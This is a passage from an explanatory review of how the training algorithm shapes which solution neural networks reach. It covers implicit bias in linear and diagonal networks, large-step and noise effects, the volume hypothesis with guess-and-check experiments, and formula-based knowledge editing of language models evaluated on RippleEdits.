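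But the small-start limit can be very hard to reach. If the training input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 4.55). The two weights now grow at nearly the same rate, so starting from a = 0.01 leads to (1.30, 3.36). To bring the first weight down to 0.1, a would have to be about two billionths. Starting this small also slows training, because the gradient is close to zero when u and v are. With three or more layers, according to Woodworth and colleagues, the starting values can be much larger and still get close to the limit.

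This example also shows that a plausible guess about the bias can be badly wrong. The weights of ordinary linear models end at the exact fit closest to their start. If the u's and v's did the same, the first weight would be 0.011 instead of 1.30. Woodworth and colleagues prove that this closest-fit rule differs in general from the one training follows, although the two agree in the limits of very large and very small starting values.

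### Learning one feature at a time

The squared-weight model is equivalent to a diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own chain of weights leading to the output. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for such networks that, when the initial weights are tiny, computes the main stages of training in a finite number of rounds, without following the whole route.

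As an example, add a third weight and a second training example. The input (1, 2, 0) should now give 5, and (0, 1, 1) should give 4. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Multiply each feature by the remaining errors and add up the results, which gives the pull on each weight. At the start the pulls are 5, 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 and 4.
2. Find the weight that will become noticeable first. Each has the same distance to cover, so the second weight wins, with the first 5/14 of the way there and the third 4/14.
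3. Fit the data as well as possible using only the weights that have become noticeable, without letting any of them change sign. The best value for the second weight alone is 2.8.
4. Repeat with the new errors, which are −0.6 and 1.2. The pulls are now −0.6, 0 and 1.2, and the third weight becomes noticeable next. Fitting the second and third weights together gives (0, 2.5, 1.5).

This fits both examples, so the algorithm stops. The absolute values add up to 4, the smallest total of any exact fit. Real training that starts very close to zero stays near (0, 0, 0) for a while, moves quickly to about (0, 2.8, 0), pauses again, and then moves to the final answer. The pauses get longer as the starting point gets closer to zero, but the algorithm skips them.

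Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm and gradient descent reach the same solution as the starting weights and step size approach zero, provided that no two weights tie. For networks with three or more layers, the penalty also depends on the relative sizes of the starting weights, even in this limit. With three layers, if all of one feature's starting weights are twice as large as another's, the penalty per unit of weight on the first feature is half as large.

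### Classification and the widest margin

With cross-entropy loss, a linear classifier's weights keep growing and never reach an exact fit, but their direction can converge. Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that if some linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly, gradient descent converges to the direction with the maximum margin, which is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example.

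Finding this direction doesn't require gradient descent. It is the direction of the smallest weights, by sum of squares, that give an output of at least 1 on every positive example and at most −1 on every negative one. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, solve the same problem.

Unlike in regression, the starting weights don't affect the final direction. Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), and it is positive. Every gradient step is a multiple of (1, 2), so a model that starts at (3, 0) has weights (3, 0) + c × (1, 2). As c grows without limit, the direction of the weights approaches that of (1, 2), which has the widest margin.

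But c grows very slowly, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the output rises. After 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are about (4.1, 2.2), and the starting weights still account for most of those values. Reaching (13, 20) would take more than 10²³ steps. The maximum-margin solution therefore describes the result of endless training exactly, but it can poorly describe a classifier trained for a realistic time.

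The loss also affects which solution training reaches. With squared error, diagonal linear networks of any depth approach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values when all their starting weights are equal and tiny. Woodworth and colleagues note that with a cross-entropy loss and D layers, the corresponding penalty is the sum of the terms |wᵢ|^(2/D). For four layers this is a sum of square roots, which isn't convex, so its minimum can be hard to find even when the penalty is known.

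### Filling in a table

Matrix factorisation is a step closer to ordinary networks. It fills in missing entries in a table, such as ratings that viewers haven't given yet, by treating the table as a product UVᵀ of two smaller ones. Take this table with one missing entry:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | ? |

Any number in the gap fits the known entries. Using 0 gives the smallest sum of squared entries. Using 0.5 makes the second row half the first, so a single mode (one pattern across rows and columns) describes the whole table. Using 0.5 also minimises the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths of the table's modes.

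Gradient descent tends to find tables with a small sum of squares when it starts from large initial weights, and tables with few strong modes when it starts from small ones. For a table with d rows and d columns that has k modes, minimising the nuclear norm recovers the missing entries from roughly d¹·² × k known entries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Minimising the sum of squares requires a number of known entries proportional to d², which is essentially the whole table.

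Width also affects which bias applies. Woodworth and colleagues found that a factorisation of width m behaves like a fixed kernel when its starting entries are much larger than 1/√m, and favours solutions with few modes when they are much smaller. So a very wide factorisation can behave like a kernel even if its outputs start close to zero.

The exact penalty that gradient descent minimises when it starts from small weights is known only in special cases. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that it is the nuclear norm when the matrices describing the measurements commute, meaning that they can be multiplied in any order. Measurements that each reveal one matrix entry don't satisfy this condition. In experiments by Woodworth and colleagues, training on such measurements still came close to the smallest nuclear norm, but there was still no general proof in 2020.

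Under a rival description, training adds one mode at a time until the table fits. Zhao and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental support for it from 2021. The two rules agree on the table above, but they disagree if the known entries are 1, 2 and 2 instead of 2, 1 and 1. The missing entry is then 4 under the single-mode rule and 1 under the smallest nuclear norm. A shortcut based on the wrong rule would fit all the known entries but predict the missing one incorrectly.

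### Larger steps

All of these results assume very small steps. With an ordinary learning rate, gradient descent cannot settle at some solutions. Near a solution, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − learning rate × curvature, where the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends. If the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, the error grows.

In the squared-weight model with the input (1, 2), the curvature at an exact fit is at least 4(|w₁| + 4|w₂|). This is 40 for (0, 2.5), 36 for (1, 2) and 20 for (5, 0). With a learning rate of 0.06, a solution is stable only if its curvature is below 33.3. This rules out every solution where w₂ is above 1.67, including (0, 2.5) and (1, 2), but (5, 0) is stable.

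During training, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches a limit of 2 divided by the learning rate, then hovers there while the loss goes up and down. This state is called the edge of stability. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) studies how training in this state changes the solution that a diagonal linear network finds.

Larger steps have an effect even when training is stable. In the squared-weight model, a step multiplies u by 1 + z and v by 1 − z, where z = 2 × learning rate × r × x. Their product uv is no longer constant, because each step multiplies it by 1 − z². From a = 1, the model ends at these weights:

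| Learning rate | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 2.010 |
| 0.025 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

With a learning rate of 0.02, the first step has z = 0.2 for the first weight and 0.4 for the second. By the end of training, uv has fallen from 1 to 0.96 for the first weight and 0.83 for the second. This drop has the same effect as a smaller starting value, and it penalizes the second weight more heavily relative to the first. Sanyal and colleagues call this effect Gain. Even and colleagues had described it in 2023.

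The Gain alone would put the final weights at (1.01, 1.99), so it doesn't fully explain the result. Sanyal and colleagues identify a second effect, the Drift. Multiplying u by 1.4 and v by 0.6 separates them slightly more than many small steps of the same total size would, and the extra separation grows with the cube of z. Here the Drift favours the second weight and offsets part of the Gain.

Early in training, the errors usually keep the same sign, so the Drift and the Gain both build up. At the edge of stability, the errors flip sign at almost every step, so the Drift from one step cancels the Drift from the next, but the Gain keeps growing because it depends on z². Training for a long time at the edge can therefore favour solutions that use many weights. In one small example, gradient descent found a solution with fewer active weights at a learning rate of 0.3, where it stayed below the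 edge, than at 0.4, where it reached the edge. But Sanyal and colleagues also show that a well-aligned Drift can outweigh the Gain, and that changing how the Gain builds up across the weights can recover sparse solutions that ordinary training misses.

The final solution still minimises a penalty, with the Gain and the Drift as its coefficients. Both are sums over the steps that training took, so although the penalty explains the result, one generally has to run the training to calculate it. If these sums could be predicted in advance, one could again find the solution by minimising the penalty directly. Smooth approximations to the oscillating steps, an active area of research, might help. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes one for gradient descent at the edge of stability, and *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) aims to connect several others.

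### Noisy steps

Random batches add to the Gain. When the gradients from two examples cancel, full-batch gradient descent leaves uv unchanged. SGD that uses one example at a time still shrinks uv at each step, because z² is positive whatever the sign of z. The noise from random batches disappears once the model fits every example, since every error is then zero.

Noise in the answers themselves never disappears. Suppose the right answer in the two-weight example is randomly 4 or 6 at each step, instead of always 5. With a learning rate of 0.01, a model that outputs 5 has z = ±0.02 for the first weight and ±0.04 for the second. One step up and one step down multiply u by (1 + z)(1 − z) = 1 − z², so the first u loses 0.04% and the second 0.16%.

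As the weights shrink, the output falls slightly below 5 on average, and the resulting error pushes them back up. This push is twice as strong for the second weight as for the first, but the shrinking is four times as strong. So the second weight shrinks overall, and over thousands of steps the model moves towards (5, 0).

The size of a affects how long this takes but not where it ends. The noise has replaced the old penalty with |w₁| + 4|w₂|, which is 5 for (5, 0), 9 for (1, 2) and 10 for (0, 2.5). A linear program can minimise this penalty without noise or training. Training on the same equation thus leads to (1, 2) from a large start, to nearly (0, 2.5) from a small one, and to (5, 0) with noisy answers.

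### Formulas for networks of finite width

Some formulas describe how training changes real networks, which have neither a known penalty nor infinite width. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one that holds for any network trained with infinitely small steps. It relies on the loss path kernel, which is the dot product of two examples' loss gradients, added up along the whole training route. The final loss on a new example is its starting loss minus the average of its kernel values with the training examples.

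They use this formula to derive a limit on the gap between training loss and test loss. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the limit correlated well with the true gap. The formula does not remove the need to train the network, because computing the kernel requires the complete training route.

Roberts and Yaida instead derive an approximate answer from quantities available before training. Their giant leap fits the training data exactly in one step only at infinite width, where all the usual algorithms end at the same function. At width n, the leap has an error proportional to 1/n. Part of this error comes from random differences between one network's kernel and the average kernel, and the rest comes from feature learning, meaning changes in the hidden layers during the leap. Using the network's own kernel removes the first part, and a much smaller step after the leap removes the other, leaving an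 error proportional to 1/n².

Roberts and Yaida also solve ordinary gradient descent to the same accuracy. Both solutions have the form

trained output = f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(y − z₀) + corrections

The first two terms are the same for both methods. They are the earlier infinite-width formula with the individual network's own kernel. The corrections depend on how the kernel would change during training, on the starting errors, and on six tables of numbers that Roberts and Yaida call algorithm projectors. The projectors contain everything specific to the training method. Four of them are zero in the two-step solution. In gradient descent, the projectors depend on the learning rate, and they don't match the two-step values even when its steps are infinitely small.

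The corrections vanish on the training examples, so both methods fit the data equally well. On other inputs their predictions differ, even when the methods start from identical weights. Roberts and Yaida write, "Clearly these algorithms have very different inductive biases!" This doesn't mean that one always generalises better, because the corrections also depend on the data.

When the kernel changes a lot, a single giant leap and many small steps can reach very different solutions, as in the squared-weight model. From any start a, the leap gives weights of exactly (1, 2). With a = 0.01, it moves the first weight's u to 25.01 and its v to −24.99. Many small steps from the same start end at (0.016, 2.492).

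In deep networks, the corrections are of the order of depth divided by width. For 10 layers of 1,000 units, that is about 1%, and the terms left out are about 0.01%, apart from constant factors. The choice of algorithm therefore matters more as a network gets deeper without getting wider. The expansion fails for ReLU, because a step can switch a unit off completely and change the output abruptly. In ReLU networks, measured changes in the kernel shrink only in proportion to one over the square root of the width. The theory covers smooth activation functions similar to ReLU, such as GELU.

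So the final function can depend on the algorithm and still be computable from the starting weights, the data and a description of the algorithm. But the computation can be very large, because some of the projectors have an entry for every choice of six training examples, which makes a trillion entries for 100 examples. Roberts and Yaida present their two-step method as a way to understand training and recommend ordinary gradient descent for training networks in practice.

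## Do solutions found without gradient descent generalise?

If the training algorithm affects which solution a network reaches, a shortcut could produce weights that fit the training data and fail on everything else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly.
2. Fitting the data doesn't determine what the network does on new inputs.
3. SGD works well because its route leads to settings that generalise.
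4. Weights found in another way may therefore fail to generalise.

The two-weight model illustrates the first two premises, and the random-label experiments of 2016 support them for real networks. The third premise is less certain. SGD has an implicit bias, but a method that skips gradient descent needs to copy that bias only if solutions that fit the training data usually generalise poorly without it.

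### Bad solutions that SGD can reach

Some solutions fit the training data but generalise poorly, and plain SGD can end at one. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained image classifiers in two stages. They first made several copies of each training photograph, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained the network to memorise them. They then trained it from the resulting weights on the original photographs with the correct labels.

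On CIFAR-10, the network ResNet18 reached 100% training accuracy from both ordinary random weights and the memorising weights, but its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the memorising ones. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with four architectures and four datasets, and the loss of test accuracy reached 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100.

Training seems to have made only a small repair to the bad weights. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, as a fraction of the length of the final weight vector. Training on the correct labels moved them by 0.95 from a random start but by only 0.21 from the memorising start. For linear models, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point, and something similar appears to happen here.

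Common additions to SGD largely removed the problem. Momentum carries over part of each step into the next one.

| Training method | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, memorising start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

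So plain SGD doesn't reliably avoid solutions that generalise poorly. It does well from a random start, and the random start may be much of the reason.

### Training without batch noise

Researchers can remove one part of SGD's training path, the randomness of small batches, by using the full training set at every step. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. With random changes to the images, it reached 95.67% accuracy, matching a highly tuned version of SGD.

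Randomly changing the images still adds some noise, so a stricter test used a fixed dataset ten times the original size. SGD reached 95.20% on it. Full-batch training reached 88.44% with longer training alone, and 95.11% with limits on the size of the gradient and an extra penalty in the loss. Without any altered images, full-batch training with these two additions reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% at standard settings and 90.07% after tuning.

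These results show that batch noise isn't necessary for generalisation, though full-batch training needed other adjustments to compensate. Full-batch training still follows the gradient for thousands of steps, so the results don't show whether gradient descent itself is necessary.

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained the image classifier VGG13 with 11 gradient methods and two others. Accuracy varied between methods, but every version generalised far better than a linear model. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the shape of the loss matters more than the choice of optimiser.

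### The volume hypothesis

Perhaps good solutions are simply more common than bad ones. Take a network with two ReLU units, in which each of the four weights must be −1, 0 or 1:

output = a₁ × max(0, u₁x) + a₂ × max(0, u₂x)

Of the 81 possible settings, 14 fit a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1. Ten of these compute max(0, x), two compute |x|, and two compute x. Drawing settings at random until one fits therefore gives max(0, x) 71% of the time.

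The function max(0, x) is common because it needs only one of the two units. Five settings of the other unit's weights switch it off, since it contributes nothing if either weight is zero. Random guessing therefore usually gives the right answers for negative inputs too if the true rule is max(0, x), but usually gives the wrong ones if the rule is |x|.

When weights can take any value, we compare volumes in the space of weights instead of counting settings. The volume hypothesis is that, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't. SGD would then find good solutions mostly because they fill most of the volume that fits the data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*.

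Low-loss regions can differ enormously in volume. If one region is twice as wide as another along every weight, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large for N weights, as Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They cite experiments in which solutions trained on deliberately wrong labels had much smaller volumes than ordinary ones. But comparing single regions isn't enough, because many small regions can together have more volume than a large one.

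### Guessing until the network fits

The most direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly and keep the first network that classifies every training example correctly, a method Chiang and colleagues call guess-and-check. They found that, with very little training data, guess-and-check and other gradient-free methods had test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

The training sets have to be tiny because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. A function that assigns one of two labels at random fits 16 examples once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. For 600 images from ten classes, the chance is 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Random networks produce some labellings more often than others, so their odds differ, but the number of guesses still grows too quickly to use more than a few dozen images.

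Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* and found that poorly chosen starting weights had worsened SGD's results. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. The networks were versions of LeNet, a small convolutional network.

With every weight drawn between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradients are tiny and training almost stops. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to suit each layer, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%.

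Guess-and-check did not benefit from the change. Scaling all the weights of a layer by a positive number scales this network's outputs by the same number, so the predicted class stays the same. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, and further training almost always improved their test accuracy.

Guessing the digit at random would be right about 50% of the time, so the guessed networks had learned a good deal from 16 images. But they still made more than four times as many mistakes as properly trained networks.

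### Separating SGD from the architecture

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. An effect that appears in both trained and guessed networks probably comes from the architecture, while one that appears only in trained networks comes from SGD. They tested LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with at most 32 training images. For each size of training set, they collected 100 networks per method that fit the training images, and repeated this with four different sets of images.

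| Change | Networks trained with SGD | Guessed networks | Chance that a guess fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | More accurate | About the same | About the same |
| More depth | The same or less accurate | Less accurate | Lower |

Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. In wider networks, SGD found solutions whose boundary between the classes lay further from the training images, while with guessing, extra width increased this distance only slightly. They attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim depth is harmful with more data.

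The effect of depth depends on the problem. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated the volumes for small networks that learn to separate points on a spiral. The most common networks that fit the training data had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

SGD also misses good solutions when it has only a few training images. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network had much higher test accuracy after training on 400 images than after training on fewer, and the weights it learned from the 400 also fit smaller training sets drawn from them.

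### Random sampling with more data

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied larger datasets by estimating which predictions guess-and-check would produce, instead of waiting for a random network to fit the data. They calculated these estimates using the NNGP kernel, which gives the probability distribution of a very wide random network's outputs. This is called Bayesian sampling because it starts from the probabilities of different functions in an untrained network and updates them with the training data.

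Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each comparison and recorded the labels each gave to a small test set. They counted networks that gave the same labels as the same function. The functions that random sampling produced often were usually the ones SGD found often, even though the probabilities of different functions could differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. This held for several architectures, for image and text data, and for other optimisers such as Adam. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

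*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) compares trained networks with random samples, using 10,000 MNIST images divided into two classes, plus 100 test images. About half of the trained networks and about half of the random samples made the same set of predictions, which contained one mistake. The average error rate was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random samples.

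Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that Bayesian sampling and the volume hypothesis make similar predictions, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian random weights. However, Mingard and colleagues assume infinitely wide networks in their calculation, and the networks they trained were also wide. Hidden layers in such networks change little during training, so one would expect trained and random networks to agree in this setting.

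The agreement is weaker when the hidden layers learn features. Mingard compared a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with its infinite-width counterpart. The overall error rates were close, but the two methods made different mistakes. On two of the test images, for example, the random samples were wrong about 75% of the time and the trained networks about 5%.

In another of Mingard's tests, a five-layer network began with large random weights. Randomly sampled networks that fit the MNIST training data misclassified 41.0% of test images, while trained networks misclassified 9.8%. But a majority vote among the sampled networks would have misclassified only about 10%. Averaging removes much of the random variation in individual networks, and training seems to end near that average.

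### Counting the networks that fit

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) measured finite-width networks without the infinite-width calculation. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each 1 or −1, and classified images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) into ten classes.

They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count rare states. It flips a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts any flip to a combination that looks rarer than the current one. If the new combination looks ten times as common, it accepts the flip only one time in ten. The search therefore spends about equal time on every combination, including the extremely rare exact fits. Guess-and-check would almost always give the most common test accuracy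 among those exact fits.

These are the results for the smallest of the three architectures:

| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
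| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Across all three architectures, small-batch training led by 17 to 27 points with 30 images and by 7 to 12 points with 600. For the deepest network, though, the lead grew slightly between 300 and 600 images on both datasets.

Pakman and colleagues think this explains why earlier studies disagreed. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found that SGD was clearly better. Pakman and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, which used much more data and a different way of estimating volumes. In many of its tests, the most common networks with low training loss matched or outperformed carefully tuned SGD, although in one case this advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

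Every method makes fewer mistakes with more data, so the gap in percentage points can shrink even when typical solutions aren't catching up. In the MNIST results above, with 30 images the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many mistakes as full-batch training, and with 600 images it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with small-batch training, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Networks with two-valued weights fitted to 600 images are also very different from the networks people use, and even at this scale some of the counts took more than 600 hours.

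Typical solutions may also have an advantage that test accuracy doesn't measure. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic to networks sampled from the more common solutions. After both had memorised some new, noisy data, the sampled networks still got about 95% of the original test problems right, compared with about 75% for the trained networks.

### A proof for data with a simple rule

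Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess-and-check generalises under certain conditions, mainly that a smaller network, the teacher, gives the right answer for every input. The basic version of the result also requires the weights to come from a finite list of values that includes zero, as they do in a computer.

Let p be the chance that one random guess computes the same function as the teacher. Guess-and-check then has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples N is at least

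N = (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

In the proof, each guess has probability p of copying the teacher, so guess-and-check rarely needs many more than 1/p guesses. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has at most a (1 − ε)ᴺ chance of fitting N examples. With enough examples, this chance is so small that guess-and-check is unlikely to find such a network before it finds a copy of the teacher.

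For example, suppose there are ten inputs, one output and 16 possible values for each weight and bias. The teacher has two hidden units and the larger network has 100. To copy the teacher, two of the larger network's hidden units must have the same 22 weights and biases as the teacher's. Its output bias and the output weights of those two units must also match, and the other 98 output weights must be zero so that the remaining hidden units have no effect. That fixes 123 of its 1,201 weights and biases, and the rest can take any value.

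The chance p is therefore at least 16⁻¹²³, or about 10⁻¹⁴⁸. For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% probability, the formula requires about 3,500 examples, while a standard bound that counts all 1,201 weights requires about 33,000. A network that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 3,500 examples about once in 10¹⁶⁰ guesses, so guessing will almost certainly find a copy of the teacher first. Finding it could still take 10¹⁴⁸ guesses, so the theorem explains why such solutions generalise but doesn't provide a practical way to find one.

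Extra width weakens this guarantee only gradually. With 200 hidden units instead of 100, the network in the example needs about 6,300 training examples. The result also depends on many different weight settings producing the same function. If each function had exactly one weight setting, random guessing would not favour simple functions.

It is unclear whether real data satisfy the main condition. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST. They calculate that their bound would match a ResNet50's error of roughly 25% on ImageNet only if a teacher existed with a twentieth of the ResNet50's width and about 159,000 weights. Nobody has found such a teacher, and ordinary training might fail to find it even if it exists.

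Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the proof to deep ReLU networks whose weights can take any value in a range. An exact copy of the teacher then has no volume, so they let each copied weight vary slightly and show that the function barely changes. Strongly negative biases keep the extra units switched off, which leaves most of the other weights free. Leaving out logarithms and constants, their bound on the error rate is

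w × d × W × D / n

where w and d are the width and depth of the teacher, W and D are those of the larger network, and n is the number of examples.

Madhow and Wang's proof also allows some wrong labels in the training data, which the network still has to fit. If a constant share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error levels off at roughly that share times the network's width. With 1% wrong labels and a width of 100, the bound is about 100% and so guarantees nothing, although the actual error could be much lower. They acknowledge that nobody could train a network by sampling this way, but they study it to find out how much generalisation comes from the architecture alone.

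### Arbitrary solutions and typical ones

The argument against shortcuts holds for arbitrary solutions. Liu and colleagues' memorising start led to weights that fit all of CIFAR-10's training photographs but were wrong on 44% of the test photographs. A method that only has to fit the training data could return weights like these.

The argument is much weaker for typical solutions. Networks whose randomly guessed weights happen to fit the training data predict far better than chance on new data, and they provably generalise when the teacher is small enough and there is enough data. The third premise should therefore say that SGD often improves on a typical fitting solution, not that SGD alone separates good solutions from useless ones. We don't know how large this improvement is for big networks and datasets, because guessing their weights directly is impossible.

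However, a shortcut usually favours some fitting solutions over others. The pseudoinverse always returns the minimum-norm solution, and a language model that writes weights bases them on the information it has about the rule, so results about typical solutions don't apply to either method. Buzaglo and colleagues note that, under their conditions, the share of fitting solutions that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the training set grows, so a method that often returns one must be biased towards them. Such a bias can be easy to introduce by accident. Toh's layer-by-layer networks, for example, fit their training points with either larger or smaller random starting weights, but did far worse between those points when the starting weights were larger.

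## Does a fact inserted by formula carry over to its consequences?

Researchers can teach a language model a new fact by changing its weights with either a formula or gradient descent, which they call knowledge editing. To compare the two methods, they can insert the same fact with each and ask the resulting models about things that follow from it. A model that has learned that the Space Needle is in Paris should say so when asked. It should also answer that visitors to the Space Needle pay in euros, which the new fact implies but doesn't state.

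### Writing a fact into one layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model usually lost the answer, then restored one piece of internal activity at a time to see what brought the answer back. Apart from activity just before the answer, the most important pieces were in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, and came mainly from the feed-forward layers. Each of these layers consists of two tables of weights with an activation function between them.

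ROME treats the second of these tables, W, as a memory. The numbers W receives are a key that identifies the subject, and its outputs are a value that carries what the model recalls about it. For a set of stored keys K and values V, the least-squares solution is W = VK⁺, with the same pseudoinverse as in linear regression. ROME adds a fact in three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 short random openings followed by the subject's name, and average what W receives at the name's last token. This gives the key k.
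2. Find an output v that makes the model give the new answer. The loss also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that other facts about the subject survive.
3. Solve for the new table W′ that turns k into v exactly and changes the outputs for the stored keys as little as possible.

The third step has a closed-form answer:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C is KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The second step has no such formula. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) states that ROME finds v by gradient descent. The descent changes only v, not the weights.

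Suppose W has two inputs and one output, with weights (3, 1), and the key (1, 1) should give 6 instead of 4. Gradient descent on this pair alone would end at (4, 2), the closest weights that fit. If the stored keys are (3, 0) and (0, 1), their outputs would change by 3 and 1. ROME's formula gives (3.2, 2.8), which also fits the new pair but changes the stored outputs less in total, by 0.6 and 1.8. Gradient descent would approach the same answer if its loss included the stored pairs and gave the new one enough weight.

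MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once by spreading the changes over several layers and solving a least-squares problem for each layer. *AlphaEdit* (2024) allows only changes that don't affect the outputs for a set of protected keys. If (3, 0) is the only protected key in the example, the new weights are (3, 3), because the second weight has no effect on that key's output. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), the protection is only approximate in practice because AlphaEdit works from a limited sample of keys. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that later training usually weakens edits. It suggests that this training can overwrite AlphaEdit's edits without raising the training loss, because ordinary text hardly uses the part of the memory that AlphaEdit changes.

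These methods are good at making a model state a new fact. In a test by Meng and colleagues, ROME succeeded for 99.8% of facts and gradient descent on a single layer for 99.6%. Fine-tuning had a reputation as a weak way to edit, but *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a faulty set-up. Earlier studies trained on each fact until the model knew it before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Cycling through all 1,000 facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one method's success on an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 75.3% to 99.7%, and from 67.2% to 91.8% on reworded questions.

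### Questions about consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of the benchmark's six question types appear below, with the accuracy of three editing methods on GPT-2 XL. MEND is a hypernetwork that modifies the gradient for the new fact before applying it.

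| Question type | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

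Of the other two types, one uses another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and the other checks that the model still lists his existing siblings. Edits carried over well to other names, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could reproduce and questions it had answered correctly beforehand, so a lack of background knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Across four models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, the editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy over all question types. Leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact worked better, beating ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX and by 29 on a 7-billion-weight LLaMA. In a sample of failures, at least 68% of the answers were new errors or refusals, and the rest repeated the old fact.

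The results were no better with newer models. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reran RippleEdits on Qwen2.5-7B, where ROME scored 14.5% and AlphaEdit 16.8%. Looking up the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 43.8%.

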